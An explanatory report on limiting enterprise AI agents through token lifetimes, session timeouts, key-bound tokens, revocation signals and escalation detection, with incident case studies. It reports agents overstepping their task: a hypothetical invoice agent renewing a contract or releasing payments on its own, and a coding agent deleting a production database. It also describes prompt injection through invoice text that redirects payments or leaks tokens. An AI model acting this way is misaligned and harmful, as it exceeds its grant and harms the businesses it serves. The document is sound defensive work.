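# Session timeouts and privilege escalation detection for AI agents in enterprise systems

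## Sessions, credentials and privileges of an enterprise agent

Session timeouts and privilege escalation detection are two ways to limit the harm an AI agent can do inside a company's systems. A timeout ends the agent's access after a set time. Escalation detection means watching for an agent that uses privileges it wasn't granted. Companies already apply both to their employees, and timeout rules developed around people who log in, work for a while and go home.

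Here, an AI agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model, carries out the action the model picks, feeds back the result and repeats until some condition ends the loop. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the runtime, opens the mailbox, queries the database and submits the payment, so the runtime needs the credentials. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) forbids the model any access to the agent's credentials, since someone who manipulated the model could otherwise get it to disclose them. Employees of Okta, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and three other companies wrote the document as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group has since adopted the text and replaced it with a draft of its own, so the details may still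 change.

A hypothetical invoice agent reads incoming invoices, matches each one to its purchase order and proposes a payment, which someone in the finance department then releases. While working, it makes 5 calls a second, each a request to one of the company's systems. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, works through a similar example.

### From a task to an open session

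An agent may start when a finance clerk types a request, a schedule triggers it, or another agent hands over part of its job. The runtime then needs a credential to prove to a service that it is allowed access.

Kasselman and colleagues take that credential from OAuth 2.0, a standard that predates agents by a decade. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that the standard was meant to stop people from having to give their passwords to outside applications. An application with the password could do far more than its job required, for as long as the password lasted. The owner could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other application too. Under OAuth, an authorization server issues the application an access token with the owner's approval. An access token is a credential that a service accepts as proof of permission until it expires. Its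 scope lists what it allows, such as "read invoices", and the token lifetime is the time between its issue and its expiry.

How the runtime gets the token depends on whether the clerk or a schedule started the work. If the clerk did, her browser takes her to the authorization server, where she logs in and approves the request. The server sends the runtime a code, and the runtime authenticates itself and redeems the code for a token. Her password never reaches the agent. The token identifies the agent in its "client_id" field and the clerk in its "sub" (subject) field. This is delegation, in which a person or agent passes authority to another agent. If a schedule started the work, there is no clerk or browser involved, so the runtime authenticates as itself and receives a token on its own behalf.

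It then attaches the token to its calls. The accounting system, or a gateway in front of it, checks the token and allows or refuses the action. A component that does this from outside the model is called an enforcement point. Some tokens carry their own scope and expiry under a digital signature, so the accounting system can verify them on its own. Others are opaque strings, and the accounting system has to query the authorization server to find out whether the string is still valid and what it permits. The query adds an extra exchange, but a service that never makes it cannot detect a revocation, the withdrawal of authority before it expires, unless it is notified.

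The agent can use the same access token for one invoice after another. A session is the bounded period in which a system accepts the agent's requests without deciding again whether to admit it. A session can outlast any single access token, because the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. In the flow Hardt describes, the runtime uses the access token until a service rejects it as invalid. The runtime then sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token, sometimes with a new refresh token, without the clerk having to approve anything again.

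Many agents reach their tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which no longer has a protocol-level session that an administrator could cut. In the November 2025 version, a server answered the agent's opening message with a session ID, and every later request had to carry it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next version, which went live on 28 July 2026 according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), drops both the opening exchange and the ID. Each request is now self-contained, and any server in a pool can answer it. A tool that needs to keep state between calls returns an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back on later calls. Only the credential and any state the application keeps last from one call to the next, so a timeout has to act on one of those.

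### What timeouts were designed for

An idle timeout ends a session after a set time without activity, while an absolute timeout ends it after a fixed time regardless of activity. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these the inactivity timeout and the overall timeout. It explains that making people log in again confirms that they are still there and have not walked away without logging out. Otherwise, someone else could use the unattended session.

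The other risk is a stolen cookie. When someone logs in to a website, the server creates a session ID, links it to that person and sends it to the browser, usually in a cookie. The browser includes the ID with each request, and the server uses it to look up what the person may do. An attacker who takes over the session can impersonate the person without breaking the login. MDN's *Session management*, a reference page for web developers, calls this session hijacking. An absolute timeout limits how long a copied cookie works. An idle timeout gives less protection here, because activity resets it and the server cannot easily tell the thief's activity from the owner's.

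The current revision of the NIST rules, SP 800-63B-4, dates from July 2025 and replaced a draft, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024). NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets session time limits according to how sure a service must be of who is logging in. At level 1, a password is enough. Level 2 requires two separate factors, and level 3 requires a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device, plus a password or another factor that unlocks the key.

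| Assurance level | Absolute timeout | Idle timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days (recommended) | optional |
| 2 | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
| 3 | 12 hours (required) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

A service must set an absolute timeout at every level, but of these five figures only the 12-hour limit is mandatory. The previous revision, reproduced in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, set two mandatory limits at level 2, 12 hours and 30 minutes. NIST has since doubled both limits for human users and made them recommendations.

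### Where the assumptions fail

An idle timeout assumes that an inactive user has left. The invoice agent leaves a fifth of a second between calls, so it would have to miss 4,500 calls in a row before even the 15-minute limit ended its session. An agent is inactive for that long when it has finished, crashed or stopped to wait for somebody, so an idle timeout won't stop an agent that is busy doing damage.

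An agent's activity also does not show that a person is present. The clerk who started the agent at five may have left by half past, and nobody was present when the six o'clock scheduled run began. NIST already warns that, in ordinary applications, access and refresh tokens may stay valid long after the user has left, and that a service must not treat a token alone as a sign that the user is present.

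Logging in again also means something different for an agent. A person who reaches the session limit types a password or touches a fingerprint reader, and in doing so decides to continue. An agent's runtime sends its refresh token and receives a new access token moments later. This shows that the software is still running and that the authorization server still accepts it, but not that anyone still wants the work done. Kasselman and colleagues see a different use for frequent renewal. Before issuing each new credential, the issuing system can check the state of the agent's software and surroundings, and it can refuse the request. This is a real check on the machine, but it does not examine the task.

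Agents also act faster than people, which matters because NIST's time limits run to hours and days. In one hour, the invoice agent makes 18,000 calls, far more than a thief could make by reading screens and clicking through menus.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP, OAuth deployments often assumed fairly short interactions between a user and an application, whereas an agent's task may run for a long time, cross several systems and need more privileges as new information turns up. The July version of MCP accommodates such tasks by documenting how an agent's software can request refresh tokens and by advising that software to keep the scopes it has already requested when it asks for more. If the software follows this advice, the agent's scope can grow during a task, and someone has to take steps to reduce it again.

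Frequent authentication is easier for agents than for people. NIST justifies sessions by arguing that people who must repeatedly present credentials look for workarounds, such as storing the secret somewhere convenient. This usability argument keeps human sessions long, but it has little force for agents, because a runtime can present a credential with every call and fetch a new one every few minutes.

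### Privileges granted and privileges used

A time limit restricts how long an agent has access. The agent's privileges during that time need a separate definition, precise enough to test against a log.

Let a privilege be a pair: an action and the resource it acts on. Let G be the grant, the set of privileges that someone authorised the agent to use for a task, and let E be the set of privileges it has exercised. Privilege escalation has occurred when E contains something outside G, or in symbols, when

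E \ G ≠ ∅.

For the invoice agent, G = {(read, invoices), (read, purchase orders), (propose, payments to approved vendors)}. A single call that opens the payroll file, or releases a payment the agent should only have proposed, is enough to add an element to E that is not in G.

Escalation also includes gaining a privilege that the agent has not used yet. Identifying this case requires another set, C, which contains everything the agent's credentials permit. If the agent was set up perfectly, C equals G, and an enforcement point that checks the credential thereby checks the grant. But C can be larger than G for several reasons, one of which is OAuth itself. An IETF draft on refresh tokens notes that a refresh token may cover more scopes than the access token issued with it, and that the application holding the refresh token has no reliable way to find out.

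A credential that outlives its task also gives an agent excess privilege, which is why session timeouts matter for escalation. A grant ends with its task, so when the invoice agent has matched the last invoice of the day, G is empty. But if its token is valid for another 50 minutes, C is as large as before. Any call in those 50 minutes is an escalation, and the accounting system will accept it. OpenAI proposes tying credentials to tasks from the start. A request to the agent creates a task token, bound to the runtime and to the person or system that made the request, and the runtime exchanges it for short-lived credentials that each cover a specific resource and action.

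A scope violation is an action that the agent's credentials permit but its task does not. For example, OpenAI's invoice agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The agent is allowed to pay this vendor, and the amount is within its limit. But a renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody asked for one. An employee would recognise a new commitment and take it to a manager. Conventional software would stop because the case falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal serves its task and go ahead.

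The call made after the day's last invoice fits both definitions, because the credential permits it but no task does. For the renewal, by contrast, an element-by-element comparison of E with G shows nothing wrong, because (propose, payments to approved vendors) is in both.

Someone who had thought of renewals could rewrite G to exclude them, but it is hard to do this for every task in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. The app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and an outsider can check the list against the code. An agent's job is instead set by a sentence from the user. If told to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", an agent in a browser should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but should have no other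 access to GitLab (a site for managing software projects) or to the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should have a different set of privileges.

A system could derive the new set of permissions from the conversation so far, but by then the conversation includes text from the issue page, which strangers may have written. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the agent's context and starting afresh would be secure, but the agent would lose everything it had learned. They leave the general problem open, and Kasselman and colleagues put the translation of a task into permissions outside the scope of their draft. The test for escalation therefore compares two sets exactly, but one of them is an estimate.

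### Token theft, steering and overstepping

Arguments about timeouts and detection often go wrong because people have different kinds of security compromise in mind. OpenAI's guide lists abuse of stolen or excessive authority, prompt injection, and excessive agency as separate failures to test for. The list is illustrative, and the guide reports no measurements of how often each failure occurs. Three kinds of compromise need to be distinguished here.

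In token theft, someone copies a token and uses it elsewhere. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction, perhaps for a larger amount. This works with a bearer token because anyone who holds it can use it. The invoice agent goes on matching invoices as before, while the thief makes calls from another machine until the token expires, or for longer if the thief can also renew it. A service can make the copy useless by requiring the caller to prove, with each request, that it holds a private key that was never sent with the token.

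An attacker can steer an agent without taking its credentials by writing text that the agent will read and that changes what it does. This is called prompt injection. For example, the footer of a supplier's invoice might state that the bank details have changed and that the balance is due today. If the agent acts on it, the calls come from the usual machine, with a valid token and the right private key. The runtime renews the token when it expires, and the attacker's influence lasts as long as the text stays in the agent's context. The invoice agent is then a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

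Christodorescu and colleagues describe eleven attacks on real agent products, including Microsoft Copilot, Devin and Claude Code, and stress that the attackers needed no sophisticated tools. They also explain why one cannot simply stop agents from taking instructions from what they read. An agent asked to summarise issue 745 may find that it depends on another issue and decide to summarise both, which is probably what the user would want. An attack works by the same mechanism but differs in where the new instruction came from and how far it moves the agent from the original task.

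Overstepping happens without an attacker, when the model infers that an action beyond the agent's task would help, as with the subscription. An investigator will find no malicious text, unfamiliar network address or stolen credential to revoke, and the agent's stated reasons may look sensible.

The different kinds of compromise do not each leave a distinct pattern in the sets. A thief with the invoice agent's token may only read invoices, which is in G, so E \ G stays empty while the wrong party collects the company's prices. A steered agent may also stay within its grant, or it may look for wider credentials. An agent that oversteps commits a scope violation when it renews the subscription, and an escalation if it finds a way to release the payment itself because the finance department is slow. One kind of compromise can also lead to another. If the model can see the token, a line of text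 in an invoice may be enough to make the agent send the token to an outsider, and the company then has a theft as well as a steered agent.

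## The case for short session and token lifetimes

The main argument for short lifetimes is that a token expires whether or not anyone knows it was stolen, while a company can revoke a stolen credential only after somebody learns of the theft. If a stranger copies a token at 10:02 and it expires at 10:05, the accounting system rejects it after 10:05, even if the company notices the theft late or never.

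Leaked credentials often keep working even after their owners have been notified. Truffle Security, a firm that looks for leaked credentials, searched code repositories, datasets, software images and build logs for access keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to CNews' *10000 украденных и распубликованных ключей к «облаку» Amazon работают* (2026), the researchers could test 10,616 of the keys they found, and 88% still worked on 10 August 2026. Some had leaked as early as August 2022, and 526 gave root access, which means control of the whole account. Amazon said it had notified everyone affected. Among the nearly 3,000 keys whose age Truffle could determine, the median age was about five years and the oldest key was 17.4 years old. A rule that disabled each key a year after issue would have disabled at least half of these keys, whether or not their owners acted on a notification.

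### How many calls a thief gets

Let r be the number of calls a thief makes per second, L the token lifetime, and t the token's age when the thief copies it. Before the token expires, the thief can make at most

N = r × (L − t)

calls. The invoice agent makes 5 calls a second. At that rate, a thief who copies a brand-new one-hour token can make 5 × 3,600 = 18,000 calls, and a five-minute token allows 1,500. If the theft is equally likely at any point in the token's life, the remaining time averages L/2, so the averages are 9,000 and 750.

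However, a thief can make calls faster than the agent does. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports on two companies whose API keys leaked from a platform for building AI applications. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that an API key lets a program open sessions without an interactive login. These keys often have no expiry date. According to the security firm Wiz, one of the leaked keys received about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, or 7 a second, and the other received about 1.7 million in 13 hours from a single address, or 36 a second. At 36 calls a second, even a five-minute token allows almost 11,000 calls. The r in the formula should therefore be the highest rate the service will accept on one token. If the service has no rate limit, a short lifetime still shortens the attack, but the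 number of calls can't be known in advance.

Thieves in these cases were also slow to start. In both, Wiz saw a single test call about 30 minutes after the theft, and heavy use only on the fourth day for one key and after seven days for the other. With a delay d between theft and first use, the formula becomes

N = r × max(0, L − t − d).

If 30 minutes pass between theft and use, a five-minute token has already expired. A one-hour token still works if the thief copied it in the first half of its life. Averaged over all possible moments of theft, the thief can make 2,250 calls with it at the agent's rate, a quarter of the earlier figure. After a delay of four days, both tokens have expired.

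Counting on that delay would be unwise. The two keys were still valid days later, so whoever held them had no reason to hurry. A thief who expected a token to last five minutes would write a program to use it at once. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* reports that Unit 42 has already found stolen AI keys in use at grey-market resale services within minutes of the theft, with charges of nearly $1 million in one case. When the security firm Permiso leaked a key as a test in 2024, intruders tried it within minutes but began heavy use only about 40 days later, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*.

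Short lifetimes also limit the harm from tokens left in stored files. Kasselman and colleagues give the example of a token in a log file or crash dump, and people keep such files for weeks. Someone who obtains last month's logs will find every token the invoice agent used that month, but if the tokens lasted an hour or less, all of them will have expired.

### When the thief can renew

The formula assumes that the thief has only the access token. But the runtime also needs its refresh token, and may well store the two together. A thief who copies both can keep renewing, just as the runtime does, and the access token's lifetime drops out of the calculation. If T is the absolute timeout and s is the session's age at the time of the theft, the thief gets

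N = r × (T − s).

Suppose the authorization server enforces an absolute timeout of 24 hours, as NIST recommends for people at its middle assurance level. A thief who steals the refresh token at the start of the session can make 432,000 calls at the agent's rate. The thief must renew access 288 times if access tokens last five minutes, or 24 times if they last an hour, but can make the same number of calls either way. Without an absolute timeout, the thief can continue until somebody revokes the refresh token.

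If the authorization server has issued the runtime its own credentials, such as a secret string, Hardt's OAuth standard requires the runtime to authenticate with them at each renewal. A thief who has only the refresh token therefore cannot use it. This protection helps little if the secret is stored in the same configuration file as the token.

The standard also describes a defence called refresh token rotation, in which each refresh token works only once. Combined with reuse detection, it proceeds as follows:

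1. The authorization server issues access token A1 and refresh token R1 to the runtime. A thief copies R1.
2. A1 expires. The runtime sends R1 and receives A2 and R2. The server marks R1 as used and keeps a record of it.
3. The thief sends R1. The server finds it in its record of used tokens, which means that two parties probably hold copies.
4. The server cannot tell which of them is the thief, so it cancels R2 as well. Neither party can renew any more, and the clerk has to approve the agent again.

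If the thief sends R1 before the runtime does, the thief receives A2 and R2, and the runtime later presents a used token. The server then cancels everything in the same way, but the thief has had access in the meantime. If the agent renews whenever its token expires, the thief has at most one access token lifetime before the runtime comes back. But the thief may have renewed moments earlier, and if the accounting system verifies tokens on its own, that last access token works for another full lifetime, so the thief's access can now last up to 2L. The following figures are for the invoice agent's rate of 5 calls a second and a theft at the worst possible moment.

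| What the thief has | One-hour access tokens | Five-minute access tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Access token only | 18,000 calls | 1,500 calls |
| Refresh token, with rotation and an agent that keeps renewing | 36,000 calls | 3,000 calls |
| Refresh token, no rotation, 24-hour absolute timeout | 432,000 calls | 432,000 calls |

Reuse detection works only if the real agent uses its refresh token again after the theft. Suppose the invoice agent finishes at 18:30 and next uses its refresh token at 08:00. A thief who takes the token that evening has up to thirteen and a half hours before the agent presents it, enough for 243,000 calls. The runtime can close this gap by asking the server to revoke the refresh token as soon as the task is finished. A thief with lasting access to the runtime's storage can also avoid detection by copying each new access token as it arrives and leaving the refresh token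 alone, so no refresh token is ever used twice.

Rotation also causes false alarms. If the network fails after the server issues R2 but before the runtime receives it, the runtime retries R1 and locks itself out. The same happens when several copies of an agent share one refresh token and renew at the same moment. An operator can allow a short grace period in which R1 still works, but a thief can also use R1 during that period.

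Cloud accounts have the same weakness. Qubole, a data-processing provider, had permission to request temporary credentials for its customers' AWS accounts. Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii prin conturi AWS* reports, based on Wiz's findings, that intruders took over two of Qubole's own accounts, used them to request such credentials between 14 and 26 October 2026, and downloaded data from dozens of companies. Although the credentials were temporary, Qubole's permission to request more of them did not expire. Some customers had stopped using the Qubole connection but never removed it.

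A thief can also use a stolen credential to create another. In November 2025 an intruder found AWS credentials in a publicly readable storage area and gained full administrator rights in under ten minutes, according to Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS*, which reports an analysis by the security firm Sysdig. The intruder changed the code of an existing function to generate access keys for an administrator, then created keys for other existing users and added a new administrator. The intruder would still have had access if the original credentials had expired at that point. The bound on N therefore holds only for a token that cannot issue credentials or create users. The invoice agent's grant does not include these permissions, but its credentials may allow both actions if someone set them up carelessly.

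### Tokens that only work with a key

Two extensions of OAuth tie a token to a private key that the runtime never sends.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) checks on every request that the caller holds the private key tied to the token. The runtime generates a key pair and keeps the private key. When it requests a token, it proves that it holds that key, and the authorization server ties the token to a fingerprint of the matching public key. For every later call, the runtime signs a short statement containing the type of request, the address it is calling, the time, a one-off identifier and a hash of the token. The accounting system checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the fingerprint. A thief who has only a copy of the token cannot sign the statement. A copied statement is of little use either, because it is valid for only one address and expires quickly.

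Mutual TLS does the same job when the connection opens. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the runtime also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server ties the token to a fingerprint of that certificate, and the accounting system rejects the token on any connection that uses a different certificate.

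Either method reduces N to zero for a thief who has copied only the token, whatever the token's lifetime. Neither method helps if the accounting system skips the check or if the private key is stored in a file next to the token. A company can avoid the second problem by generating the key in hardware that signs with it but won't release it.

An intruder who can run code on the agent's machine can still get signatures from that hardware. With DPoP, the intruder might sign a batch of statements dated in the future and use them later from elsewhere. Each statement contains the hash of one token, so the whole batch becomes useless when that token expires. This gives a company a reason to keep even key-bound tokens short-lived. The accounting system can also require a fresh random value in each statement, which the intruder could not have known in advance.

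### The Salesloft Drift theft

The best-documented token theft from an AI product took place in August 2025. The product was Drift, a chat agent that businesses put on their websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Drift needed access to each customer's other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, so it held OAuth tokens for those connections.

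The intrusion began months before anyone stole data through Drift. According to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and downloaded several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the account when CyberScoop reported on the notices that September. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens.

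Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the Drift tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce systems. The researchers work for Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant, which Salesloft later hired to investigate. The intruder first ran queries to count the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and then retrieved records. On 9 August the intruder also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

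On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application. By then, the stolen Salesforce tokens had remained valid for at least twelve days. The email tokens lasted longer. The intruder used them on 9 August, and Google revoked them after its investigation confirmed the misuse, which it announced on 28 August, nineteen days later.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In a September follow-up, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The true number of victims is probably between the two, since some of the potentially affected organisations may not have lost any data, and some victims may not have disclosed their losses.

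Neither Google nor Salesloft says how long the stolen tokens were meant to last. The Hacker News reports that the intruder took refresh tokens as well as access tokens. If so, the lifetime of the access tokens made little difference, because the intruder could renew them. By renewing them for twelve days, an intruder making 5 calls a second could make about 5.2 million calls. An absolute timeout of 24 hours on the refresh tokens would have cut off an intruder who had copied them once and left. But an administrator at every customer would have had to reconnect Drift every day, and few businesses would accept that for a chatbot meant to answer visitors around the clock. The timeout would also have failed against an intruder who could return to Drift's AWS environment for the new tokens. Mandiant's final summary dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025, more than two weeks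 past the revocation, though it does not say that the intruder could still read tokens at the end.

Even a token that lasted only a few minutes might have given the intruder enough time. One of the queries that Salesloft published returns up to 2,000 support cases. At the invoice agent's rate, the formula allows at most 1,500 queries with a five-minute token. If Salesforce answered that many, the intruder would have up to 3 million cases. The intruder also searched the exported data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Revoking or expiring a Drift token doesn't invalidate a password that a customer pasted into a support case.

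Binding the tokens to keys held on Drift's own machines would have suited this theft better. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says the intruders stole and replayed the tokens, and key binding prevents replay from another machine, provided that the keys were not stored in the same AWS environment as the tokens. A cruder measure, accepting Drift tokens only from known network addresses, would also have made a Salesforce system refuse the intruders' calls. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses, and the intruders' traffic came from rented servers and from Tor, a network that hides where its users are.

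Still, both companies concluded that lifetimes should be shorter. Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to set session timeouts to limit how long a compromised session lasts, and Salesloft shortened the sessions on its internal systems. The clean-up supports them on one point. Salesloft could invalidate all the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift with API keys, and each had to revoke the old key in the other provider's system. Keys with an expiry date would have stopped working even if the administrator never revoked them.

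### AI keys stolen from Railway's customers

In October 2026, intruders broke into Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications. They were after the API keys for AI models that customers had stored in their application settings. Railway's own *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) says the intruders decrypted stored settings for at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. Unauthorised use of the stolen keys cost an estimated US$740,000, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

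Railway's timeline contains evidence for both sides. At 07:28 UTC on 20 October, the intruder exploited a flaw that exposed a credential belonging to Railway's build servers, the machines that turn customers' code into running applications. An alert reached an engineer at 13:58, and Railway revoked the credential at 17:28, ten hours after the exploit. Nobody noticed for the first six and a half hours, which is the situation expiry is meant for. A credential that expired with each build might have stopped working during that time, unless the intruder could read its replacement from the same server.

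The intruder used the build credential to obtain a copy of Railway's source code and found a misconfigured authentication mechanism in it. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*, this mechanism issued temporary cloud credentials, which the intruder used to reach the systems that held customers' encrypted settings and the means to decrypt them. Cooper and colleagues believe the intruder used AI agents to search for weaknesses, and temporary credentials give little protection against someone who can use them immediately.

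Railway expelled the intruder on 21 October and invalidated every user session and token that evening. It could not cancel the AI keys, which OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers had issued, so each one worked until its owner or the provider cancelled it. If the applications had fetched short-lived tokens from the AI providers instead, their settings would have contained no long-lived key to sell, although each application would still have needed a way to prove its identity to get those tokens.

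### Lifetimes in current products and protocols

A company's software may not allow very short tokens. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and tokens, enforces a minimum access token lifetime of five minutes, including for AI agents. The only reason it gives is that the minimum applies across its whole platform. Okta plans to lower the minimum for agents and meanwhile advises customers to combine five-minute tokens with their own validation logic, which runs when the server issues a token. It also warns that changing the lifetime affects every application that uses the same authorization server, so a company that shortens the invoice agent's tokens may also shorten those of its payroll software.

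Renewal adds too few calls to explain a five-minute minimum. An invoice agent that runs all day makes 432,000 calls, and five-minute tokens add 288 renewals, or less than 0.1%. Tokens that last 30 seconds would add 2,880 renewals, still under 1%, and would limit a thief to 150 calls. But very short lifetimes have other drawbacks. If two servers' clocks differ by half a minute, one server may reject a 30-second token on arrival, and an outage of the authorization server would halt every agent within seconds. Renewal also becomes a problem in long tasks. A company that can't set lifetimes below five minutes can still reduce the number of calls a thief can make, N, by lowering the agent's call rate, r. Limiting the agent to one call a second reduces N from 1,500 to 300, and some designs go further and count operations directly.

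The protocols agents use to pass work to one another leave token lifetimes to whoever configures them. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares three of these protocols. One of them, Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), follows OAuth 2.0 and uses bearer tokens together with signed tokens that the paper describes as short-lived. Hardt's OAuth 2.0 standard sets no maximum lifetime. It recommends that the authorization server tell the application how long a token will last, but the server's operator chooses the lifetime, so "short-lived" can mean five minutes at one company and a day at another.

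The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), hosted by the Linux Foundation, also accepts bearer tokens. It supports mutual TLS and message signatures but requires neither. Louck and colleagues tested an ACP implementation and found serious integrity and confidentiality flaws, which they attribute to this flexibility, especially the optional signatures. If an agent uses ACP with a plain, long-lived bearer token, neither a check on who presents the token nor an early expiry limits what a thief can do with it.

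### Steered agents and single calls

Expiry protects much less against prompt injection than against token theft. If an agent accepts false bank details from a supplier's invoice, its runtime still renews its tokens on time, so the agent proposes the same false payments with five-minute tokens as with one-hour tokens. An absolute timeout eventually ends the session, but if the invoice is still in the folder when the next session opens, the agent may read it and propose the false payments again. If the attacker instead gets the agent to send out its token, the bound on N applies to that copy.

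Even without theft, short lifetimes help limit the misuse of a token after its task is done. If the runtime stops renewing tokens when the task ends, a five-minute lifetime limits the remaining access to at most five minutes.

A short lifetime does little to stop an agent that oversteps in the middle of its task. Renewing the document-signing subscription, for example, takes one payment proposal. In April 2026 a coding agent used an API token with broad permissions to delete the production database of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. The AI Incident Database lists the incident on its *Railway API* page. A service normally checks a token when a call arrives, so a token that expired one second after the call arrived would still have allowed the deletion.

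## The case for revoking access when a warning arrives

An authorization server sets a token's expiry time when it issues the token, before anyone knows how the agent will behave. Supporters of revocation want access to depend on what the agent does afterwards. An agent that raises no alarm could then work all day without interruption, while one that does would lose access within seconds. Revocation would also stop a steered agent, whereas short token lifetimes hardly affect it. Once the company revokes the invoice agent's session, the runtime can't renew the agent's token, and the agent stops proposing payments based on the false bank details in a supplier's invoice.

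For years, companies had no standard way to notify other systems of a decision to revoke access. Knowles (2025) reports in *OpenID launches first global standards for real-time security alerts* that services relying on another system's login received no security updates after a user logged in. Sessions could stay exposed for days or weeks after the user's role or device changed. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes login standards, announced three final specifications for sending these updates between systems.

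### How a service finds out

In OAuth, token introspection is when a service checks with the authorization server whether a token is still valid. If the company revoked the invoice agent's token a second ago, the server responds that the token is no longer valid, and the accounting system rejects the call.

OAuth's token revocation standard, RFC 7009, covers a different exchange, in which an application sends the authorization server a token to cancel. The invoice agent's runtime might do this with its refresh token at the end of the day. The cancellation takes effect at the server that issued the token, but an accounting system that verifies signatures on its own receives no notice of it.

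Someone responding to a break-in may not have the tokens that need to be revoked. The Global Token Revocation draft therefore lets a security tool or login system name a user and ask an authorization server to revoke all of that user's tokens. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), a paper on revocation at the gateways between agents and tools, lists the draft's February 2026 version as work in progress.

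With the Shared Signals Framework, one system (the transmitter) reports changes to the services that need to know (the receivers) in signed messages called security event tokens. *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) explains that the two sides agree beforehand on the types of event, the people or systems they concern and the method of delivery. The messages follow a second specification, the *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, or CAEP (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025). CAEP covers "human or robotic users", so a company can use it for agents without waiting for a new standard.

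### From an alert to a refused call

Suppose the invoice agent starts proposing payments to unfamiliar bank accounts, and the company's monitoring detects this. The identity provider, which handles the company's logins, is the transmitter, and the accounting system is one of its receivers.

1. At 10:02:00 the monitoring system raises the agent's risk. The identity provider sends a "risk-level-change" event with the new level, HIGH, the previous level, LOW, and a reason.
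2. A company policy ends any session at HIGH. The identity provider cancels the refresh token and signs a "session-revoked" event, which contains the session's identifier, the time of revocation and the word "policy" to show what triggered it.
3. The accounting system verifies the signature, checks that the event is addressed to it, and adds the session to a list of revoked sessions.
4. At 10:02:20 the agent proposes another payment. Its access token has three minutes left and a valid signature, but the session is on the list, so the accounting system refuses the call.
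5. The runtime tries to renew the token and gets a second refusal. The clerk now has to approve the agent again.

Step 4 works only if the accounting system can match the token to the session named in the event. A CAEP event can also identify sessions by user, device or company account, and the revocation then applies to every matching session. Since the invoice agent acts on the clerk's behalf, an event that names only the clerk could end her own sessions too. The refusal affects only new calls, so work already under way may continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) discusses this problem.

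A receiver can respond less drastically. CAEP's "token-claims-change" event reports a new value for something in the token, such as the user's role. The identity provider could change the agent's role to one that can read invoices but not propose payments. Another event, "credential-change", reports that someone has created, changed or deleted a credential. It could have helped against the intruder who used stolen AWS credentials to create new access keys, if the receivers treated an unexpected key as suspicious.

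A receiver can also use the signed message to measure part of the delay. In Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's example, the message is issued 168 seconds after the revocation. The numbers are only illustrative, but an agent making 5 calls a second would make 840 calls in that interval, before the event left the identity provider.

### The damage bound with an alarm

Let A be the detection delay, the time from the theft until a person or a program orders the revocation. Let P be the propagation delay, the time from that order until the service refuses calls. A thief with a token of lifetime L and age t can then make at most

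N = r × min(L − t, A + P)

calls at a rate of r per second. Whichever comes first, expiry or revocation, ends the access.

With instant detection and a 20-second propagation delay, the thief can make 100 calls at the invoice agent's rate of 5 a second. If the company takes a day to notice, A + P is 86,420 seconds, and the number of calls depends on what the thief stole. The following figures assume the theft happens just after the server issues the token.

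| What the thief has | Detection at once | Detection after a day |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute access token only | 100 calls | 1,500 calls |
| One-hour access token only | 100 calls | 18,000 calls |
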